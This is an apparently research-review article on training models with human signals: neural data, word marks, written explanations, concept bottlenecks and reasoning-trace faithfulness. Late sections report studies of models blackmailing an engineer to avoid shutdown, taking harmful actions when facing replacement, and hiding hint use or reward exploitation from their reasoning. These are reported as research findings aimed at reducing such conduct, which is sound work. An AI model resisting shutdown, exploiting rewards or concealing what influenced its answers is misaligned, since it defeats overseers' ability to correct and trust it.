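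The mouse data turned out to be unnecessary. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid, 2024) found that the similarities from the mouse model had a correlation of 0.83 with the images' pixel similarities. It kept the loss but replaced the brain similarities with a crude rule. The target is 1 if the pixel similarity of two images is above 0.8, −1 if it is below −0.8, and 0 otherwise. Networks trained on these targets were about as robust to noise and to two kinds of attack as networks trained on the mouse data.

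Neither version helped against a third attack. Both made networks rely more on broad patterns of light and dark and less on fine detail, where many adversarial changes occur. The method looks like a useful form of regularization that researchers happened to find using mouse brain data. Using raw pixel similarities without the rule's cutoff gave smaller and less consistent gains.

Recordings from monkeys give a less clear result. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs Using a Deep CCA Neural Data Regularizer* (2022) used responses from about a hundred neurons per animal in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Training with shuffled recordings gave accuracy on ordinary images within 0.4 points of training with the correct ones, but the network trained on the correct recordings was more robust to adversarial attack. This is some evidence that the content of the recordings matters,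 although the two networks also used different values of λ (0.5 for correct, 0.75 for shuffled), which could also affect robustness.

V1 responds to simple features such as edges, so it may be the wrong place to look for human-like concepts. In 2022, Joel Dapello and colleagues instead used recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. They reported that networks that matched IT more closely tended to be more robust to attack.

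Other work raises doubts about inferior temporal (IT) cortex as a source of robustness. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) measured how much adversarial images disturb individual IT neurons in macaques. It suggests that adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, may already produce representations as stable as the monkey's. If so, copying individual IT neurons would add little further robustness.

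Robust networks also don't necessarily resemble brains. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from macaque IT and V4, an earlier visual area. Adversarial training made the networks much less like ordinary networks but no closer to the monkeys' neural activity. The title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) suggests a similar finding about how models sort images.

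Adversarial training also remains the stronger defense. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review, the most successful defenses combine it with massive data augmentation. The review also covers several studies that report better robustness after training with neural data, but it identified no attempt to train a network purely to imitate neural data at scale and then attack it. All the studies it found added neural recordings to ordinary training on labels, so regularization is an obvious alternative explanation for the improvement.

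### Shape and texture

The best-known case for human-like vision uses no human data in training. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly answered "cat", while networks trained on ImageNet tended to answer "elephant". Knights attributes this bias to training photographs in which shape and texture occur together, so a network can classify them by texture alone.

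Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that shape still predicted the label but texture no longer did. Networks trained on these pictures relied more on shape and handled many kinds of image distortion better. Knights, like many others, cites this as a case where more human-like processing made a network more robust.

But the repainting both made networks favor shape and exposed them to a much greater variety of images. In 2021, Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and colleagues separated these effects by training networks on different combinations of natural photographs, edge drawings and repainted images. Repainting was essential for high robustness to distortions such as noise and blur, but a network's reliance on shape did not clearly correlate with its robustness. They concluded that the variety of styles produced the robustness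 and that the shape bias was a by-product.

This is the same problem as with the two teachers and the mouse recordings. A procedure can make a network both more human-like and more robust without the first change causing the second, as apparently happened in the shape and mouse experiments. The clearest evidence that human content matters is the human-aligned teacher's small advantage, which is in learning from one example, not in robustness. Testing the students of both teachers on BREEDS and ImageNet-A would show whether the advantage extends beyond that.

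## Do marked words and written explanations help language models on new data?

Training on marked words or written explanations has helped language models on new data in several experiments, but the gains depend heavily on the loss function, the amount of training data and the size of the model.

### Pulling a model toward marked words

*Explanation regularization* scores each word by how much it influenced the model's label, then adds a loss that grows with the gap between these scores and the human marks. One common score multiplies the numbers that represent a word by their gradients.

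Suppose a model labels "The film was truly wonderful" as positive, and a person has marked only "wonderful".

| Word | Human mark | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0.1 |
| film | 0 | 0.6 |
| was | 0 | 0.1 |
| truly | 0 | 0.2 |
| wonderful | 1 | 0.4 |

By these scores, the model relied most on "film", which won't help it with restaurant reviews. The simplest loss is the average gap between the last two columns, here (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.32. To reduce it, training has to lower the score for "film" and raise the score for "wonderful". Another option, the order loss, penalizes the model only when a marked word scores lower than an unmarked one. It starts at (0.4/0.6 − 1)² ≈ 0.11 and reaches zero once "wonderful" scores 0.6, even if "film" stays at 0.6.

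Joshi and colleagues ran the main early study of how this affects performance on new data. They trained a small language model on SST, a dataset of sentences from movie reviews, and tested it on reviews from other sources. They also trained it on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For that task, the table gives F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed examples and false alarms. The first and fifth rows are in-distribution, and each score averages three runs.

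| Test data | No marks | Average gap | Squared gap | Order loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, movie sentences | 94.2% | 94.1% | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| Amazon, products | 90.7% | 92.0% | 90.6% | 89.5% |
| Yelp, restaurants | 92.1% | 94.6% | 92.2% | 88.0% |
| Long movie reviews | 89.8% | 95.5% | 90.0% | 84.5% |
| e-SNLI, inference | 76.2 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 79.1 |
| MNLI, inference | 46.2 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 55.3 |

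None of the in-distribution gains was statistically significant. The best out-of-distribution gains were much larger, as expected if the training protects models from shortcuts. The gaze studies mostly did not find this pattern.

But the choice of loss could reverse the effect. The order loss lowered accuracy on all three kinds of unfamiliar reviews but gave the best result in the table on MNLI. All the losses score about the same on held-out SST sentences, so a developer who had only those would have little basis for choosing. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the order loss is too easy to satisfy, as in the example above. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same loss reached 95.5% on the long movie reviews when they applied it to attention weights instead of gradients.

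Three runs is also very few. On the long movie reviews, the ordinary model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs, which is more than the 5.7-point gain. Joshi and colleagues count the average-gap loss among the methods with significant OOD improvements, but a rough calculation from their published averages and spreads suggests that chance could explain this gain. The gain on MNLI is less likely to be due to chance.

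With the average-gap loss, the spread between training runs shrank from 6.8 points to 1.3 on the long movie reviews and from 2.7 to 0.3 on the restaurant reviews. D'Amour and colleagues had described similar differences between runs. The marks may have ruled out some of the worse solutions that training can reach by chance, although general regularization might do that too.

In their tests with slightly edited sentences, Joshi and colleagues counted how often a model got a whole set right, meaning the original and all its edited versions. For movie reviews, this share rose from 73.9% to 81.5% with the average-gap loss. For inference, the squared-gap loss raised accuracy on the edited sentences from 43.7% to 52.0%, but the share of whole sets the model got right stayed at about 16%. A model that had learned to use the words that matter should have improved on both measures.

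*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023), a later method, trains the word scores directly. One network selects the most important words and another predicts the label. The human marks train only the selector. Further losses train both networks so that the prediction is good when based on the selected words alone and poor without them. The paper reports better accuracy than earlier methods, both in-distribution and OOD. But the method differs from earlier ones in much more than its use of marks, so this result doesn't show how much the marks contribute.

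### A word list does about as well

To reduce the work of marking each sentence, Joshi and colleagues took existing lists of words that tend to express sentiment and marked those words wherever they occurred. With the average-gap loss, the lists gave 92.0% on product reviews, 94.1% on restaurant reviews and 95.8% on long movie reviews, compared with 92.0%, 94.6% and 95.5% for the marks made for each sentence.

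This matters for the claim that such training teaches a model to process text as people do. A reader's marks depend on the sentence. In "I expected a wonderful film and got this", few people would mark "wonderful" as the reason for a negative label, but a word list marks it anyway. If the list works just as well, the model is probably learning that words like "wonderful" and "dreadful" matter and words like "film" mostly don't, rather than how a person reads a particular sentence. That is useful human knowledge and applies to restaurants as well as movies, but it is closer to the facts researchers used to program in by hand than to a way of reasoning.

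On the artificial test sentences, several methods that used sentence-by-sentence marks failed less often than the ordinary model, but only one method that used lists did. So the marks may contain information that the lists lack and that ordinary reviews rarely test. The comparison also covers only sentiment, and nobody could write a list of words that show one sentence follows from another.

Much of the benefit may not depend on which words are marked. Joshi and colleagues' main comparisons don't include words marked at random, and some of their results would be odd if the marks taught a skill. Marking a random 15% or 50% of the training sentences gave 86.2% and 89.8% on the long movie reviews, no better than marking none. Marking 5% gave 96.5% when they chose sentences on which the ordinary model's strongest word scores were low.

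Joshi and colleagues also timed the annotators, who needed about 110 seconds to mark words in a sentence whose label they knew and 141 seconds to label a new sentence. Starting with 1,000 labeled sentences, adding half an hour of marking (16 sentences) improved the model about as much as adding 24 hours of labeling (615 new sentences). With 48 hours, labeling was better. Joshi and colleagues think the new labels helped slowly because they came from different annotators than the original ones. Even so, 16 marked sentences seem too few to teach a model much about reading. Shrestha and colleagues' regularizer, which uses no marked words, also needed only 1% of the data.

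A better match with the marked words also does not prove that the model relies on them. Ferreira and colleagues later found that researchers had overstated this link.

### Writing the explanation after the label

In *self-rationalization*, the model learns to write an explanation along with its label. Given the sentences "A couple play in the tide with their young son" and "The family is sitting down for dinner", it should write "contradiction" and then explain that the family can't do both at once.

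The model usually writes the label before the explanation, because earlier work found that this order gives more accurate labels. The explanation therefore can't help the model work out its answer. Any benefit has to come from how learning to write explanations changes the model's weights.

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested whether this training steers models away from shortcuts. In their inference data, "sleeping" tended to go with contradiction and "outdoors" with entailment (the second sentence follows from the first). Sentence pairs that shared most of their words were especially likely to be entailments. They collected test examples in which such cues pointed to the wrong label. They also used pairs that people had edited to change the label, and HANS, a set of pairs designed so that relying on shared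 words often fails.

They trained more than 700 models, with 140 to 774 million parameters, from three families: BART, GPT-2 and T5. With little training data, explanations made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust on the inference task. With more data, explanations made every model except the larger BART worse on some tests. Results for the T5 models were mixed, and explanations made them worse on HANS at every amount of data. Within a family, the larger model usually benefited more. On a second task, answering commonsense questions, most changes were small enough to be noise.

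To check whether the content mattered, they shuffled the explanations so that each was paired with the wrong example. These are the results for the larger BART model with 1,000 training examples.

| Test | No explanations | Correct explanations | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 84.6% | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Edited pairs | 71.2% | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| Misleading cues | 73.8% | +2.0 | −2.5 |
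| HANS | 50.2% | +0.4 | +0.9 |

Ross, Peters and Marasović conclude that the content of the explanations matters, and their evidence is better than that of most studies of human signals. Training with correct explanations beat both training with shuffled ones and ordinary training, so harm from the shuffled explanations can't account for the whole difference between correct and shuffled. But the gain over ordinary training is only one or two points, and on HANS all three versions did about as well as guessing.

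The kind of explanation also affected accuracy, and the results don't fit the idea that models learn to reason from explanations. In one commonsense question, about where to get a dog, the correct choice is a pet store and the wrong ones include a park and a neighbor's house. For questions like this, people had written explanations of why the right answer is right, explanations of why the others are wrong, and a paragraph combining the two. Training on explanations of the right answer raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Training on explanations of the wrong answers lowered it by 4.1 points, and training on the combined paragraphs lowered it by 2.3.

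A careful person would compare the options, so the combined paragraph is arguably the best record of human reasoning. Cutting it to the same maximum length as the first kind didn't help, so its greater length isn't the problem. Ross, Peters and Marasović suggest that explanations help when they stay on the topic of the right answer. If so, the model may mainly be learning to associate "dog" with "pet store", which would be most useful when it has few training examples.

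Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger out-of-distribution evaluation in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*. They trained about 700 versions of T5-Large and OLMo-7B to write a label and an explanation, then tested them on 19 other datasets. These datasets covered tasks including inference, checking claims against evidence, and detecting false statements in summaries.

Yang and colleagues found that models trained on up to 128 examples per class often did about as well on the new datasets as models trained on the full source dataset. In one case, training on the full dataset gave clearly worse results. People rated OLMo-7B's explanations from 0 to 1, and the model scored 0.64 after training on 128 examples per class from a dataset with human-written explanations, but 0.41 after training on all of it. Yang and colleagues suspect that the longer training made the model forget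 some of what it had learned earlier.

The source of the training data had a larger effect than the method of selecting examples. OLMo-7B reached an average F1 of 63.2 after training on fact-checking data with explanations written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and 55.7 after training on image captions with explanations written by people. The two datasets also differ in subject matter and text length, so this gap doesn't show that machine-written explanations are better.

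The study measures how well self-rationalizing models transfer to new data, but it doesn't compare them with models trained on labels alone, so it doesn't show whether the explanations improved the transfer. Yang and colleagues also report that models that predict labels more accurately write better explanations. Part of this link is automatic, because their scoring model compares each explanation with the correct label, and an explanation for a wrong label will usually score badly.

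### Larger models and machine-written explanations

More recent studies use larger models and usually have another model write the explanations, because human-written ones are expensive. The explanations still look like human reasoning, but the individual explanations don't come from a person's judgment.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, with and without explanations from GPT-3.5. The explanations came before the answers, so they could affect the answers directly. Training with explanations lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks but raised it by more than 40 points on all four sets of math problems, where the written steps do part of the calculation.

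They then replaced the explanations with blank tokens of the same length. The harm disappeared, and the models did about as well as those trained on labels alone. So the harm came from what the models wrote, not from the format or the extra computation.

In a sample of 100 such errors, 57% of the explanations were illogical, 23% only restated the question, and 18% made sense but missed the point. For example, one model labeled a news item "business", explaining that it was about a company's decisions. The item reported that the computer company Sun Microsystems had postponed a user conference, and the right label was "science/technology". Many of these tasks don't need written steps, and writing them gives the model more chances to go wrong.

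Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, identify a different problem, which is that long explanations crowd out the labels during training. A typical loss averages the error over every token the model should write. If the label is one token and the explanation is 49, the label accounts for only 2% of the average. Shi and colleagues average the two parts separately and add them:

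L = (average loss per label token) + (average loss per explanation token)

With separate averages, the label counts as much as the whole explanation. Tests compared this method with others on Chinese-language tasks such as reading comprehension and detecting a writer's stance, using Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On tasks the models had trained on, only separate averages consistently beat training on labels alone. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average scores were 88.8 with separate averages, 88.5 with labels only and 84.4 with the explanation written after the label in the usual way.

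Crowding out might also explain part of the harm that Ross, Peters and Marasović found with larger datasets, since a model can learn more from labels when there are many of them. They didn't vary the weighting, so this is a guess.

Shi and colleagues then trained models on every task except one and tested them on the task left out. The table shows the published scores averaged across four such unseen tasks.

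| Model size | Before training | Labels only | Labels and explanations | Gain from explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.3 | 35.8 | 43.9 | 8.1 |
| 1.8 billion | 40.7 | 58.0 | 62.2 | 4.2 |
| 7 billion | 62.0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 1.1 |

The explanations helped models more on unseen tasks than on tasks they had trained on. When models trained directly on these four tasks, explanations added an average of 4.4 points for the smallest model and 0.3 points for the largest in the table.

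But the gain shrinks quickly as the models grow. This isn't just because the larger model had little left to learn. It scored 52.4 on the unseen linguistics task with labels only, and explanations added less than a point. Sutton's argument predicts this trend, but a simpler account also fits. A small model may learn facts and phrasing from the much stronger model that wrote its explanations, while a bigger one already knows most of that. Training on shuffled explanations would help separate these accounts, but the study doesn't include it.

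Shi and colleagues also point out that their 7-billion-parameter model beat an untrained 72-billion-parameter one on two of the unseen tasks. Training on labels alone was enough to beat the larger model on one of these tasks, reading comprehension (80.8 against 80.0).

Ross, Peters and Marasović found that larger models benefited more, which seems to contradict this trend. Their largest model had 774 million parameters, and their explanations came from people. Perhaps explanations help only models that are capable enough to use them but can't yet do the task well without them.

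### Teaching the reasons for a rule

The clearest recent case for training on reasons comes from work on model behavior rather than labeling accuracy. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) aimed to make Anthropic's model Claude act well in situations unlike its training data. They tested it in fictional dilemmas where it could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests.

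The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did the right thing. This only reduced the rate to 15%. They then generated new responses to such dilemmas using instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still did the right thing in every example, but now it more often said why. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

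Another dataset consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, so the assistant never has to act in a dilemma of its own. Training on about 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the best result from the test-like dilemmas, which had taken 85 million tokens. The advice-trained model also did best on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehavior. Training on test-like cases had improved the test scores without reducing misbehavior in such audits.

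The comparison between 15% and 3% is the best evidence that the reasons themselves matter, because the assistant behaves well in both datasets. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%. This result is harder to interpret, because rewriting can improve the advice as well as the reasons behind it.

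This is quite different from imitating a human process. Nobody recorded how people make ethical decisions, and Claude wrote the reasons itself, with the constitution as a guide. The researchers also turned off Claude's extended thinking for these datasets, so "reasoning" here means the explanation a user sees, not the text in which a model works toward an answer. The model learns the justification for a rule, which indicates what other cases the rule should cover. Explanation regularization instead shows a model which evidence a person used in one case.

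In a small experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that written explanations can change how a model generalizes from examples. They wanted to teach a model a general value through examples of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These examples fit several values, including a liking for affordable things and a liking for American things. Before this training, one copy of the model read documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another read documents that explained them by American culture. After both copies trained on the same cheese examples, the first preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

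This is a cleaner control than shuffled explanations. Both sets of documents are coherent and fit the examples, so neither copy learned from misleading text. General regularization also can't explain why the two copies generalized in different directions.

Li and colleagues also used the method on dilemmas in which a model discovers that its company plans to replace it. Training first on documents about the intended principles and then on simple conversations cut one model's rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5%, and another's from 54% to 7%. Training on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%.

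However, the second model did about as well without the documents when given enough training conversations that included written reasoning. Explaining the values behind a set of rules made the models behave better in new situations than the bare rules did, but so did adding many more specific rules in a document of the same length. The explanations had a clearer advantage on one failure, in which a model twists its own rules to justify a harmful act. The first model did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations.

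## Can training change a model's explanation without changing its computation?

A process loss acts only on a measurement of the model's computation, such as its attention weights. Training can lower that loss by changing how the model reaches its answers, or by changing little more than the measurement. The second has happened in text classifiers trained on marked words and in networks meant to decide only through human-named concepts. Models that write out their reasoning also often omit things that affected their answers.

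### A shortcut with no gradient

The linear cow classifier described earlier couldn't satisfy a gradient penalty in this way. Its gradient with respect to the background was the same everywhere, so the only way to shrink the gradient was to rely less on the background. Suppose instead that the classifier uses the background through a step function:

score = +1 if background > 0, and −1 otherwise

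In training, the background has strength +2 in pictures with a cow and −2 in the rest, and the model answers every picture correctly. The gradient is zero at every training picture because a small change to the background doesn't change the score. For example, the score stays at +1 when the background's strength is near +2. The penalty is therefore zero for any λ. But the model's answer still depends only on the background, so reversing the backgrounds makes every answer wrong.

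Real networks mostly use smooth functions, which can closely approximate a step. If the score is tanh(3 · background), where tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, the gradient at a training picture is about 0.00007. With λ = 15, the penalty is less than a ten-millionth, compared with 2.4 for the original linear classifier.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) found a milder version of this in a small network. The data had two features, and the researchers penalized the network's gradient with respect to the second. Small changes to that feature near the training points didn't affect the network's answer, but the boundary between the two classes curved away from those points, so larger changes did. Strongly penalizing large weights straightened the boundary, but this can also reduce accuracy.

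Their alternative is to change the irrelevant features during training and require the right answer anyway:

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + ε·m), y)

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss on answers, α is the weight on the second term, m is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for the others, and the maximum is taken over changes ε of size at most κ. With the step function, a change of more than 2 moves the background across the step and produces a wrong answer, which raises the loss. If κ is only 1, this loss fails to penalize the shortcut, just as the gradient penalty does.

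This method also works less well when there are many irrelevant features. In one linear example from Heo and colleagues, the relevant feature gets a weight of K/(K + D), where D is the number of irrelevant features and K is higher when the relevant feature is less noisy. If K is 10, the weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature and 0.09 with a hundred. They got their best results by combining the two methods.

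### Marked words and the layer that training changes

Explanation regularization, which trains text classifiers to rely on marked words, can fail in a similar way. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024), Ferreira, Titov and Aziz used one scoring method in the loss and checked the trained models with others. If a model really relies more on the marked words, the other methods should also give those words higher scores.

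They used three methods in the loss. Top-layer attention is *local*, because it uses only the last layer's attention weights. Attention rollout and gradient times input are *global*, because they also depend on the earlier layers. The difference matters because each layer mixes information between words. Suppose an early layer copies information about "film" into the position of "wonderful", and the last layer attends only to that position. Top-layer attention then gives "wonderful" all the credit. Rollout, which combines all the layers' attention weights, divides the credit between the two words.

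They also trained the network in two ways. Joint training adds the explanation loss to the label loss, as earlier studies did. Constrained training minimizes the label loss while keeping the explanation loss close to the lowest value the network can reach.

The models trained on movie sentences. In the table, "match" is the chance, in percent, that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one. The independent check is DecompX, a global method, not used in training, that follows each word's contribution through the network. The last column averages the published F1 scores on four sets of unfamiliar reviews, with 15 training runs for each model.

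| Training | Match, method in the loss | Match, DecompX | F1, unfamiliar reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | n/a | 57.5 | 90.1 |
| Joint, top-layer attention | 35.6 → 78.6 | 57.8 | 91.0 |
| Joint, attention rollout | 27.9 → 28.7 | 57.4 | 90.9 |
| Joint, gradient times input | 50.7 → 53.8 | 57.6 | 90.4 |
| Constrained, top-layer attention | 35.6 → 87.6 | 56.8 | 89.8 |
| Constrained, attention rollout | 27.9 → 89.1 | 81.3 | 88.1 |
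| Constrained, gradient times input | 50.7 → 81.5 | 64.8 | 82.0 |

Joint training on top-layer attention more than doubled its match with the words people had marked, but the DecompX match hardly changed. When Ferreira and colleagues checked each layer, only the top layer's scores had become more human-like. The computation in the lower layers, where the model could still use unmarked words, seems to have stayed much the same. With the global methods, joint training hardly improved even the scores used in the loss. Improving those scores made the label loss worse, and the researchers chose their settings by the label loss, as most developers do.

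All three joint versions still did slightly better on unfamiliar reviews. Much of the improvement came from fewer bad runs, which fits the narrower spread Joshi and colleagues found. So explanation regularization can help on new data without making the model rely more on the marked words, and better results alone are not evidence that the model relies on them more.

Only the constraint on a global method clearly changed what the models relied on, and the models trained with it did worse on unfamiliar reviews. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that relying more on the marked words doesn't seem to cause the improvements on new data. Across models, they also found no correlation between how well the scores matched the marks and how well the models did on new reviews.

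These results don't establish that relying on the right words hurts generalization. With the rollout constraint, F1 fell by 3.3 points on familiar movie sentences and by only 2.0 points on unfamiliar reviews, so the models got worse at the task in general. The gradient constraint had less effect on which words the models relied on, but scores on unfamiliar reviews fell by 8 points. On one of the four datasets, its scores had a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, so some of those runs may simply have gone badly. The study also covers only one small model and one task, and a heuristic produced the marks for the training sentences.

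In their VisFIS study of visual question answering, Ying and colleagues also found that agreement between a model's explanation and human annotations correlated with correct answers only when the explanation was faithful.

### Concepts that carry extra information

A more direct approach is to build the explanation into the network. The first part of a *concept bottleneck model* predicts concepts that people have named, such as a bird's wing color and beak shape. The second part predicts the species from those concepts alone. This should make the model's prediction depend on reasons a person can understand.

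The second part usually receives the concepts as probabilities, which can carry much more information than a yes or a no. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had to tell odd digits from even ones through two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all the 4s and 5s from the data, so the true answer to both concepts was always no. A model that used only those answers would have got 50%, but theirs got 69%.

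It worked because the probabilities also depend on what the digit looks like. For example, a 9 might get a slightly higher "is a 4" score than a 0, and the second part can learn to use such differences. Researchers call this *leakage*. In this experiment, the first part finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so leakage can occur even when the first part isn't trained to improve the final answer.

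Training both parts together makes leakage worse, especially when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the label depended on whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, while the jointly trained concept model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third number.

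*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) describes how this could matter in medicine. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its tumor-grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change this hidden information, and the recommendation could shift for reasons unrelated to the grade.

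The standard loss doesn't prevent this, because it trains each score to predict its concept but doesn't penalize it for carrying other information. One simple option is to round every concept score to yes or no before the second part of the model uses it. Rounding removes fine gradations, but it lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can capture a surprising amount about the data. Adding a spare unit for whatever the list leaves out didn't stop leakage either.

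*Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces the single bottleneck with a tree of small decisions, each with its own few concepts. It proves that a tree with m decisions needs about m times as many random, meaningless concepts to separate the classes as a single bottleneck does. Leakage is therefore harder but still possible.

Leakage scores can also mislead. Parisini and colleagues developed two, which compare how much information the predicted concepts carry, about the label or about one another, with how much the true concepts carry. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied these scores to four designs. The design with the best scores, almost exactly zero on both, predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Extra information in the concepts therefore wouldn't help it predict the label, and the concepts don't explain its answers despite the low leakage scores.

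*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model can't reliably identify reptiles from a list of concepts that omits "scales". On this view, the important test is whether the model responds properly when a person corrects a concept. The paper proposes training the model to answer well when all the concepts have their true values.

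But a person checking hundreds of concepts will usually correct only a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) found that such partial corrections can still make the answer worse, more so when the list of concepts is incomplete. This could happen, for example, if the leaked information makes up for a mistake in a concept. Correcting the concept leaves that adjustment in place, and the answer becomes wrong. The paper added a loss that penalizes the model whenever correcting one more concept raises its error. Combined with the earlier objective, this loss made harmful corrections much rarer and less harmful without reducing accuracy.

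### How often reasoning models mention a hint

Written reasoning is harder to check, because nobody has a list of everything that might have influenced the answer. Researchers therefore add a known influence by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favors option B. If the hint changes the model's answer to B, they check whether the reasoning trace mentions the hint.

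The best-known figures come from a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which Young (2026) summarizes in *Lie to Me*. When a hint had affected its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

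Young then tested 12 open-weight models, several of them from late 2025 and early 2026, using the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer and 53.9% for hints about the user's opinion.

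The newer figures are higher, but they're hard to compare with the older ones because the newer rates depend on who or what judges the traces. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 points. The differences between models within the study are more reliable.

A keyword search also found hints in about 87.5% of the traces but in only about 28.6% of the final answers that users see. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and are mainly there to support the chosen option, so they leave out much of the trace.

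Training only on outcomes could make reasoning traces less faithful. *RFEval* (2026), a faithfulness benchmark, reports that reinforcement-learning-style training can have this effect even when answers stay accurate. Penalizing what a model writes in its visible reasoning can also change that text more than the model's behavior.

### Changing the explanation to see if the answer follows

Mentioning a hint doesn't show that the model used the rest of its trace. Researchers test whether it did by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step and deletes everything after it, so the model can't recover the original value from later steps.

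*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared two versions of this test. The model, Qwen3-4B, followed chains of two to six made-up facts of the form "the r of X is Y" and wrote down each intermediate result. For every step, the researchers prepared a version of the facts in which that step gave a different result, so they knew what the final answer should become.

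In the first test, they edited the result in the model's text and let the model continue. The answer changed to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases. In the second, they left the text unchanged and replaced the model's hidden representations of the result with those from a run in which the model had written the other result. The answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they made the replacement at a random place.

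They conclude that editing the text overstates how much a model relies on its written steps. Part of the gap may come from the second test's limits, since the same kind of replacement changed the answer only 83% of the time when applied to the original fact in the prompt. Either way, most of the written steps determined the answer, which counts against a strong version of the surface-resemblance view.

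The result was weaker for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose answer followed the replaced step in 68.4% of two-step problems but only 29.7% of six-step ones. The tasks are also simple lookups with invented words, so the results may not carry over to mathematics or code.

### Making the answer pass through the explanation

Training on explanations is more likely to shape the computation when the model can't easily reach the answer without them. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) studied small models trained on artificial chains of calculation. The models learned to work through the written steps when those steps contained few errors, but not reliably when they contained more. They were also more likely to use the steps when skipping one required learning a much more complicated rule. The paper's hypothesis is that training favors the simpler of two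 methods that work about equally well. If so, training on written steps could change a model's method when following them is simpler than the alternative, but would do little to prevent a shortcut that is simpler still.

Developers can also reward a model directly for relying on its reasoning trace. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) proposes deleting a random step during training and rewarding the model if its answer changes. But a model could also earn this reward in an unintended way. When a model checks its work, its answer should often stay the same after a step is deleted, so the reward would discourage such checks.

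Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, change how training updates the model instead of what it rewards. They require three things of a faithful trace. It must contain enough information to determine the answer, the question must add nothing further once the trace is known, and changing the trace must change the answer. If P is the question, C the trace and A the answer, the second condition is

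I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

where I measures how much P reveals about A when C is already known. An unmentioned hint violates this condition, because it affects the answer without appearing in the trace.

One of their methods stops the answer from attending directly to the question during weight updates, so the answer has to draw on the trace. Another, CoT Gradient, leaves the computation unchanged but lets only the trace's tokens contribute directly to the weight updates.

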